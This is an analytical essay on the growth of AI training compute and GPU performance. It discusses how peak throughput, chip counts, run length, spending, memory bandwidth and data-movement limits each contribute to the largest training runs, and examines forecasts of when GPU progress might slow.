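NVIDIA no longer leads AMD in peak FP16 throughput. In 2017, the V100's peak was five times that of AMD's best datacentre GPU, which had no matrix units. AMD added them in 2020, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put the MI355X's peak 12% above the B300's.

The next table shows the FP16 peaks recent chips would have if peak throughput had grown from the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s at each of the two measured rates since 2022. The figure for TPU v7, Google's 2025 chip, is half its stated FP8 peak.

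| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit peak | H100 plus 62% a year | H100 plus 36% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 2,606 | 1,830 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 2,489 |
| MI355X | 2025 | about 2,500 | 4,230 | 2,489 |
| TPU v7 | 2025 | about 2,300 | 4,230 | 2,489 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 4,000 | 6,865 | 3,385 |

Every chip in the table is below the 62% line, and those from 2025 are close to the 36% line. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit throughput grew by about 42% a year. A rate of 62% is therefore too high for the most recent years, although this doesn't show that Epoch AI's method is right, since all the figures are for matrix units.

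Manufacturers have devoted much of the new hardware to narrower formats. SemiAnalysis reports a 3.5-fold gain in dense FP4 for Rubin, which puts the chip at about 35,000 trillion FLOP/s. Moving a training run from an H100 to a Rubin raises peak throughput per chip at most fourfold if the run stays in BF16, and 18-fold if it goes from FP8 to FP4.

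## How much hardware contributed to the growth of training compute

Since 2010, the training compute of notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Peak throughput per chip grew by 36% or 62% a year, depending on how researchers count matrix units, so faster chips can't explain most of that growth. The rest has to come from more chips, longer runs and higher utilisation, which are the other factors in the training compute identity.

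### How researchers estimate the compute of a training run

Most published estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI's database. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, when a developer doesn't report a figure, Epoch AI usually estimates it in one of two ways. The first is to count operations from the model's size and training data, for example with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The second is to multiply the chips' peak throughput by their running time and an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI prefers the first method because guessing the utilisation adds error.

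The two methods of estimating training compute can give quite different results, as they do for Llama 3 405B. Counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s give 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30% and 5.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

When developers disclose little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores or its cost. It labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. Its database counts an FP8 operation the same as an FP32 one, so part of the recorded growth comes from less precise arithmetic.

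### From tenfold a year to fourfold

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. They attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found slower growth of about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022.

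A few unusual models can strongly affect the trend. Amodei and Hernandez's data ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go and spent most of its compute simulating games. When Epoch AI updated the 2022 study with three times as many estimates, it left AlphaGo Zero and a related program out of its preferred trend for the largest models. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, because they raise the starting point.

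| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without the Go programs | After 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

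Epoch AI summarises the growth of training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. Over ten years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about ten, since fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1 million and fivefold growth by about 10 million.

In December 2026, Our World in Data put the growth in training compute since 2010 at about 4.3 times a year. The highest estimate in the data was 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

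The training compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is below what the older trend would predict. Epoch AI had tested its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model of March 2023 would take 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10²⁵. Extending the same calculation to September 2026 gives 1.9 to 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Compute grew only about threefold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. If the GPT-6 Astra estimate is off by up to threefold in either direction, the rate could be between 2.2 and 4.1 times a year, so a slowdown is likely but its size is very uncertain.

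About half of the notable models have no training compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading ones. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish filled part of this gap on December 4, 2026, when he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some far less. He said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and he credited better algorithms for much of the recent gain in ability.

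One of those outsiders was Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8. After the disclosure, he cut his guess to about a quarter of that. Anthropic's prices were consistent with his first guess, but also with other combinations of model size, number format and utilisation.

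### Dividing the growth among the four factors

This growth can be divided among its factors using logarithms, as peak throughput growth was divided between clock speed and parallelism. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, chip growth of 36% a year accounts for ln(1.36)/ln(4.5), or 20%, of the growth, and the other three factors must grow by a combined 3.3 times a year. Chip growth of 62% accounts for 32%, and the other factors must then grow by a combined 2.8 times a year.

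Epoch AI measured the factors directly, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The table also includes Epoch AI's separate estimate for utilisation, and the shares are calculated from all four growth rates. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, except for utilisation, which has a 90% interval.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 25% |
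| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 38% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 31% |
| Utilisation | 1.10 times | 1.0 to 1.2 | 7% |

Multiplied together, the four rates give growth of 4.0 times a year, close to the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for the training compute of the same group of models. The two figures needn't match exactly, because many models lack data for at least one factor. The growth rate for utilisation is the weakest of the four, since it comes from only 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out of its own breakdown.

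These are the best figures for the chips' share because they cover only the chips that companies used to train large models. The result does depend on the starting year. If the data start in 2017, chip throughput grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.4, probably because more of the early runs used chips without matrix units.

A few famous examples can understate the growth in the number of chips per run. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google run on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's run on 16,384 H100s in 2024. This gives a growth rate of 46% a year, well below the 69% in the table. But Google had already trained Gemini Ultra on more chips than Meta used, though these were Google's own chips and it never reported how many.

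Data on whole computing clusters support the same split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 AI supercomputers built from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. In Epoch AI's data, chip throughput times the number of chips grew by a factor of 2.4 a year.

### The same split in dollars

A company that wants more compute can buy more chips or keep them busy for longer, and both cost money. Measured in dollars, the number of chips and the length of the run therefore combine into a single factor, spending:

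training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar.

If utilisation stays the same, FLOP per dollar grows as fast as peak throughput per dollar. Epoch AI puts that growth at 30% a year for leading AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply 41%, since they found that FP16 throughput doubled every 1.43 years and launch prices every 5.03. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year, the split is:

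| Throughput per dollar | Share from better value | Spending growth needed | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more a year | 17% | 3.5 times a year | 83% |
| 41% more a year | 23% | 3.2 times a year | 77% |

An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found that FP32 throughput per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. This falls within the range of 30% to 41%, so that range doesn't depend on one dataset.

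The spending column is calculated by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in throughput per dollar. Direct estimates of the growth in training costs are lower. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2 to 3 times a year for eight years, which would make spending responsible for 46% to 73% of the growth in compute. Multiplying the middle estimates of annual growth in cost (2.4 times), throughput per dollar (1.35 times) and utilisation (1.1 times) gives 3.6 times a year, which is short of 4.5. The gap could come from number formats or from errors in the prices. Even so, spending is the larger factor in nearly every combination of these estimates.

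Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data give a cleaner result because performance and cost come from the same systems. Hardware cost doubled every year, while performance doubled every nine months. On a log scale, higher spending therefore accounted for nine twelfths, or 75%, of the growth in performance, and improved performance per dollar accounted for the other 25%.

### Why launch prices are weak evidence

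Many datacentre GPUs have no public price for a single chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to estimate the B300's price from that of a board with several B300s. Large buyers negotiate their own terms, and Epoch AI noticed that the GPUs with known prices tend to be the faster ones.

Chip prices also depend on the buyer and seller. Epoch AI estimates $25,000 for an H100 and $30,000 for an H800, the export version with the same peak throughput. A TPU v5p costs Google, which designs it, about $6,000 and has slightly less than half the throughput of an H100, so matching an H100 costs Google about $13,000. Much of the difference between that and the H100's price is probably NVIDIA's profit margin, which reflects demand more than the quality of the chip.

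Such differences in price can change a growth rate a lot. Epoch AI's price for an A100 is $12,000. Throughput per dollar grew by 23% a year from the A100 to the H100 if the H100 is priced at $25,000, but by only 13% a year if it is priced at $30,000.

Prices also change after launch. GPU-hours became about 30% more expensive in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a dollar spent renting the same chips bought about 23% less compute.

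Chips are only part of the cost. Colossus, the xAI system that led Pilz and colleagues' list in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. That figure includes servers and other hardware but not electricity.

The most recent spending data imply faster progress than launch prices do. The large cloud companies' capital spending rose 70% in 2025, while the new AI computing capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. This would mean 59% more capacity per dollar. Some of that gain may reflect companies moving money from other equipment to AI chips.

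### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips from 2016

Suppose a company could buy only P100s, NVIDIA's best datacentre GPU of 2016, and wanted to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. At a utilisation of 40%, the identity gives:

| | P100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 throughput | 21.2 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Power rating | 300 W | 700 W |
| Chips needed | 1.36 million | 29,300 |
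| Power for the chips | 409 MW | 20 MW |
| Energy over 100 days | 983 GWh | 49 GWh |

The company would need 47 times as many P100s as H100s and 20 times as much power. These ratios don't depend on the utilisation or the length of the run, as long as both are the same for the two chips. With 29,300 P100s, the run would take almost 13 years.

If an H100 costs $25,000, a P100 would have to cost less than about $540 to do this run more cheaply, even with free electricity.

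A cluster this large would be hard to build but conceivable. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, but the chips alone would need more power than the 300 MW that all of Colossus used.

The assumption of equal utilisation favours the P100. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 1.36 million P100s would have an unexpected interruption about every two minutes. Meta lost up to 17 minutes of useful training per interruption on average, so the P100 run could not make progress without very different software. The P100's FP16 arithmetic also keeps its running totals in FP16, which is risky for training. Its peak in FP32 is half as high, so the run would need twice as many chips.

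Comparing a P100 with an H100 overstates the progress of hardware because it includes the one-time gain from matrix units. Performance grew 82% a year between the two chips, which on a logarithmic scale is 40% of the growth in training compute, at 4.5 times a year. The share is smaller if the comparison ends with the first training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's data, the first such model was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, almost nine years after the P100. If Grok-3 was trained on H100s, the 47-fold performance gain between the chips is 29% of the growth in training compute over those years, on the same scale.

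### Did hardware enable the growth?

Epoch AI wrote in its study of 470 GPUs that better price-performance had led to much larger training runs and so "centrally contributed" to recent progress in AI. Spelled out, the argument for hardware needs four premises:

1. The chips that companies train on became much faster.
2. Training programs turned the higher peaks into higher attained throughput.
3. Each dollar and each watt therefore bought more training compute.
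4. Without these gains, companies would not have made up the difference with more money, power and time.

The peak performance of the chips used to train the largest models grew by 41% a year. Programs seem to have achieved this gain in practice, since the few available figures show utilisation, the share of peak performance a program reaches, rising slightly.

Each dollar probably bought more computing performance over time, though the price data are poor. The evidence on power is better because chips' power ratings are public. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of AI supercomputers doubled every year while their performance grew 2.5 times a year, so performance per watt rose by 26% a year.

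The argument can fail at the fourth premise. According to Pilz and colleagues' trends, performance grew by a factor of 256 from 2019 to 2025, while power and cost each grew by a factor of 64. With the performance per dollar and per watt of 2019, a system like Colossus would have needed about 1,200 MW instead of 300 MW and cost about $28 billion instead of $7 billion. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1,900 MW at the end of 2025. So someone could perhaps have built that system, but probably not in early 2025 and not for one company's use.

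The premise appears to hold for the largest recent runs. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing this in 100 days at 40% utilisation would require 12.8 million P100s, and the chips alone would draw 3,800 MW, twice the power capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

### The objection that spending did more

In every breakdown above, higher spending contributed more to the growth than better chips did. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. The claim that hardware enabled the growth is false if "enabled" means "supplied most of".

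But a small share of the growth on a log scale can still be a large amount of compute. At Epoch AI's growth rates, training compute rises by a factor of about 91,000 in eight years. If chips didn't improve and everything else stayed the same, it would rise by a factor of 5,900, and the final run would use only 6% as many FLOP. At the full growth rate, training compute rises by the missing factor of 16 in less than two years, so eight years of better chips brought the largest runs forward by about two years.

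If hardware had not improved, spending would probably have been different too. Companies spend more on training when a dollar buys a better model, so cheaper compute is one reason spending rose. Using logarithms to split the growth in compute between hardware and spending credits all of that increase to spending. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. It could also go the other way, since a company with worse chips and strong competitors might have spent even more to keep up.

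Growth before 2018 seems to have depended less on new chips than later growth did. The training compute of the ten largest models grew faster in those years, and Epoch AI suggests that researchers were catching up with what existing hardware allowed. Their experiments had been small compared with the hardware they could have used, so they could scale up on modest clusters of GPUs until runs reached about 10²² FLOP. After that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

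### The objection that deep learning shaped the chips

NVIDIA designed much of the improvement in chips, including matrix units and low-precision number formats, for deep learning. The improvement was therefore not entirely an outside cause of larger training runs, although it is treated as one in this argument.

In Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's thousandfold gain, narrower numbers and complex instructions account for 77% on a log scale, and the manufacturing process for 13%. The process would have improved anyway, because phones and other processors need it too. But without customers who trained neural networks, NVIDIA would have had little reason to fill its chips with low-precision matrix units. The same customers paid for the larger clusters. Demand for training therefore contributed to both faster chips and larger clusters, so the 25% from chips is not an independent contribution of hardware.

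Demand alone doesn't explain the growth of training compute. Customers wanted faster FP64 arithmetic for decades but never got a thousandfold gain in ten years. Low-precision matrix units worked because neural networks tolerate rounding errors and consist mostly of matrix products, and because chipmakers had transistors to spare. Hardware built for other purposes first made deep learning practical. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image model that drew wide attention to deep learning, on two GPUs made for video games. Since about 2016, deep learning has also driven the development of hardware while continuing to depend on it for its own progress.

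Training runs as large as today's required better hardware, but hardware wasn't the main source of growth in training compute, and for the last decade it hasn't been an independent source.

### Installed compute is a different quantity

News reports often cite growth in the world's total AI computing capacity rather than growth in training compute. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This quarterly total has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

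The total stock of AI compute that companies had bought tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of the year. Not all of it was running. If chips take one quarter to install, the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation, and if they take two, 12 million.

Most of this capacity doesn't train leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the compute in operation. The rest runs recommendation systems, open models and other programs. The leading developers also use their chips to serve customers and test ideas. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You describes companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best way to train.

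The spending data have the same problem. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those rates are close to the spending growth that the dollar split requires, but they cover all of the companies' computing, so they can't confirm it.

At 40% utilisation, performing GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute in 100 days would take about 275,000 H100s, or 1.4% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The compute of the largest run can therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips for years if developers give it a larger share, or more slowly if they use new chips to serve customers.

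Peak FLOP/s is also a weaker guide to capacity for serving customers than to capacity for training. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6.

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre is a closer guide to training compute, because a training run works best on chips with fast connections between them. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3 times a year. It also finds that the training time of leading language models grew 1.4 times a year from 2020. If both rates continued, and developers used the whole of the largest site for one run, training compute could grow 4.6 times a year without any change in utilisation.

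## What could slow GPU progress

From the H100 to Rubin, the 16-bit peak throughput of NVIDIA's best chip grew by about 42% a year. Continuing at that rate requires more transistors per chip, memory that keeps up with the arithmetic, and more electricity for data centres. Any of these could run short, and researchers have tried to estimate when.

### Memory bandwidth since the V100

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs grew by 22.6% a year from 2007 to 2025, while FP16 throughput grew by 62% a year. FP16 throughput per unit of bandwidth therefore grew by 32.5% a year. In Epoch AI's older set of 47 machine learning chips, bandwidth doubled about every 4 years and FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years.

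If the ridge point (throughput per unit of bandwidth) kept rising by 32.5% a year, it would be 17 times as high after a decade, and many kernels that are compute-bound today would become memory-bound.

The ridge points of individual chips don't follow that trend. The last two columns of the table give the side length of the smallest square matrices whose product is compute-bound. This length allows a fair comparison between formats because it accounts for FP8 numbers taking half as many bytes as FP16 numbers.

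| Chip | FP16 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Ridge point in FP16 | Smallest side, FP16 | Smallest side, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 | 87 | – |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.90 | 139 | 417 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.55 | 201 | 604 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 886 | 886 |
| H200 (2024) | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 618 | 618 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 844 | 844 |
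| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 625 | 1,367 |

Matrix units raised the ridge point almost fivefold in one year, between the P100 and the V100. In the nine years since, it has risen only 50%, or 4.6% a year, and Rubin's is lower than the H100's. The gap between compute and memory bandwidth has therefore stopped widening in FP16. Much of the 32.5% trend comes from the one-time jump from matrix units.

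The gap between compute and memory bandwidth is still widening in FP8. NVIDIA lists Rubin's dense FP8 peak at 4.4 times its FP16 peak, compared with two times for earlier chips. A layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights needs about 510 tokens to be compute-bound in FP8 on Rubin, compared with 318 on an H100. Training runs normally have thousands of tokens per layer, so this has little effect unless a company splits each batch among so many chips that each gets only a small piece.

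Chipmakers can increase bandwidth by adding memory, but the memory is scarce. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to a Korean news report, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs a month, which requires more than 576,000 stacks. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* already listed HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, as the constraints on chip production.

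NVIDIA also fell short of its bandwidth target. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 trillion bytes per second. In October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA had quietly lowered its specifications for memory and for the links between chips. The original memory figure would have put the ridge point at 182, but the current figure is 13% lower.

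### The largest run that fits into three months

A larger model usually needs more training tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a widely used estimate of the best balance between model size and training data, a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. The training program updates the weights once per batch, so a larger model needs more updates unless batches grow as fast as the number of tokens. If the run has to finish in three months, each update must also be quicker. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses this constraint to calculate how large a training run can get.

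An update has to pass through the model's L layers in order, forwards and then backwards. In their simplified model, each layer has two matrix products in each direction. If t is the shortest possible time for one product and the exchange of its results, an update takes at least 4 × L × t. A model with N weights and batches of B tokens needs 20N/B updates. For these to fit into a run of length T,

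N ≤ T × B / (80 × L × t).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a time of about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix product on an A100. They added another 4.5 microseconds for the network, so t is 9 microseconds. With 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run, the largest model that can be trained has about 440 trillion weights. Training it takes 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

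Adding GPUs cannot raise this limit, because it doesn't shorten the chain of steps. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this limit the "latency wall". It reports that latency has improved more slowly since the V100 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Utilisation starts to fall in much smaller runs, because of bandwidth. When more GPUs share a batch, each gets a smaller piece of every matrix product and spends more time moving data per FLOP. Suppose a server needs at least a d × d block of weights and b tokens at a time to keep its matrix units busy. The largest run at full utilisation is then

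FLOP = (1/480) × (B/L × C × T / (d² × b))²,

where C is the server's multiply-adds per second. The network sets d, which is 4C/3 divided by the numbers a server can receive per second. Memory sets b, which is C divided by the numbers it can read per second while writing just as many. For a server with eight H100s, d is about 26,400 and b is 591, so the limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Substituting d and b into the formula shows that the limit grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and shrinks with the fourth power of arithmetic throughput. Doubling arithmetic throughput alone would cut the largest efficient run to a sixteenth of its size. The H100's limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly lower than the A100's 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its arithmetic throughput improved more than its connections did.

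A company can exceed the bandwidth limit if it accepts lower utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. With the cube root, eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilisation and do four times as much work.

### How firm the data movement limits are

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a full simulation that includes caches, several network levels and a search over ways to divide the work. They counted scaling as efficient while utilisation stayed above 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives results for models that use all their weights for every token. The batch-size result of 3 × 10³⁰ comes from Epoch AI's account.

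| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| H100 servers, batch size grows with tokens to the power 0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| H100 servers, batch size grows with compute to the power 0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

Batch size is the input that matters most and the least certain one. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to change the weights, but beyond the critical batch size, the extra precision hardly helps. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, an exponent of about 0.17. DeepSeek's researchers reported a much higher exponent of 0.33, though many of their models trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

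The exponent of 0.47 comes from a 2024 study led by a different Zhang from PipeWeave's. The study's formula gives a batch of about 100 million tokens for a model at the 2 × 10²⁸ limit. Meta already used batches of 16.8 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers. Putting Llama 3 405B's batch size and layer count into the closed formula raises the H100's limit elevenfold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

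Newer hardware also raises the bandwidth limit. The calculation assumed H100 servers, in which NVLink joins eight GPUs, but in a Rubin rack it joins 72. If the whole rack counts as one server, the bandwidth limit is about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, based on NVIDIA's 16-bit figures. Latency would then be the tighter limit, since by the same method it alone would end efficient scaling at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Both figures are probably too high, because the full simulation gave only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for H100s joined entirely by NVLink.

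Rubin may also have lower latency. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a faster way for Rubin GPUs to signal that data has arrived, which avoids repeatedly checking a flag. NVIDIA didn't say in its talk how much time this saves on each exchange.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, which now looks too early. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 21 below that threshold. If compute grows 3 to 4.3 times a year, runs would reach the threshold between late 2028 and mid-2029. Money could become the tighter limit soon after. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

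### A forecast based on transistor size

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast an end to GPU progress in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, measuring performance as peak FP32 throughput on ordinary cores. They considered 21 GPU properties and kept the six that had a plausible causal link to throughput and changed steadily over time.

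The number of cores alone explained 94% of the variation in throughput on a log scale (an R² of 0.94). Memory bandwidth explained 80%, process size 51% and clock speed 48%. Process size is the length in nanometres by which manufacturers name each generation of chipmaking. The researchers chose cores and process size together, which explained 95%. All six properties explained 97%, but the two-variable model scored better on a test that penalises extra inputs. The fitted formula is

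log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size).

On average, core counts grew by 29% a year and process size shrank by 14% a year. For the fastest GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted separate trends to the chips with the most cores and the smallest process sizes, and extended these trends until they reached two limits.

GPU progress could slow when transistors can't shrink any further. One GPU performance model sets a hard boundary at about 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and puts most of the probability on limits below 3 nanometres. After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, so the second limit is the number of transistors a core needs. The lowest number in the model's data was 600,000 per core, while GPUs for machine learning had at least 2.4 million. The model puts most of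 the probability for this limit between those two figures.

The forecast uses 1,000 random draws of the limits on transistor size and core count. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and core counts stop growing in 2033. Throughput is forecast to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 FLOP/s.

The high R² supports a forecast less than it appears to. Peak FP32 throughput is by definition twice the core count times the clock speed, so core count was bound to predict it well. The data also mix cheap and expensive chips from the same year, and the fit mostly shows that GPUs with more cores are faster. A forecast depends on how core count changes over time, and release date explains only 41% of the variation in core count.

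The height of the predicted plateau depends partly on which trend Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended, and not only on physics. When they repeated the forecast for the median GPU, it levelled off at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, higher than their forecast for the fastest GPUs. They acknowledged that the limit should be the same for both and trusted the forecast for the fastest GPUs more.

### Testing the forecast on later chips

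The next table shows the formula's results for newer chips, based on their core counts and process sizes. The A100 falls within the period of the original data and serves as a baseline.

| Chip | Cores | Process | Predicted FP32 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 6,912 | 7 nm | 18 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 16,896 | 4 nm | 52 | 67 |
| B200 | 18,944 | 4 nm | 57 | about 72 |
| Rubin | 28,672 | 3 nm | 94 | 130 |

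The predictions for the three later chips are 20% to 28% too low, probably because the formula has no term for clock speed and these chips run faster than the A100. That is a fair result for such a simple formula, though it uses core counts that nobody knew in 2022.

The forecast fits growth over time less well. It predicted that the fastest GPUs would double their FP32 throughput every 2.69 years, or grow by 29% a year, but throughput grew by only 18% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Even so, Rubin has passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the bottom of the predicted plateau, before the earliest date in the forecast.

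The slower growth isn't good evidence that transistor size is the cause. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 but only 1.7 times as many cores. Transistors per core rose from 4.7 million to 11.7 million, whereas the model predicts an eventual fall. NVIDIA could have built many more ordinary cores but chose to use the transistors for other things, especially matrix units.

### What the transistor model leaves out

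For training, the prediction's largest omission is matrix units. Rubin's matrix units peak at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, four times the top of the predicted FP32 plateau. A plateau in ordinary FP32 throughput could therefore have little effect on training runs.

But matrix units can't replace smaller transistors indefinitely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reports that Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's FP4 training throughput with only 1.6 times as many transistors. In FP16, Rubin has 1.8 times the B200's throughput, so each transistor delivers only about 10% more. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists NVIDIA's claimed gains over the GB300 rack as 1.6 to 5 times. Nearly all the improvement per transistor now comes from narrow number formats, which can't get much narrower than 4 bits.

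**More dies per chip.** Blackwell and Rubin each combine two compute dies, and VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin*, a hardware seller's guide, lists four for Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027. A second die adds more cores of the same kind, which doubles peak performance for work as parallel as a matrix product. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected larger chips to change little, citing Pollack's rule, under which ten times the area gives only about three times the performance, but that rule describes making a single processor core more complex. Their stronger argument is that a chip with twice as much silicon costs more, so throughput per dollar may not improve.

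**Node names.** A process name such as "4 nm" no longer gives the size of anything on the chip. The H100, a 4 nm chip, has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so each takes up a square with sides of about 100 nm. On the C870, a 90 nm chip, the sides were about 840 nm. Between the two chips, the number in the name shrank by a factor of 22, while the transistor spacing shrank by a factor of 8.4.

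Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defended using process size by showing that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor, but the physical limits they collected apply to different parts of a transistor. The 0.7 nanometre figure is the width of a fin in a laboratory prototype, while another estimate puts the shortest workable gate at about 3 nanometres. A fin can reach its limit while other dimensions, including the spacing between transistors, can still shrink.

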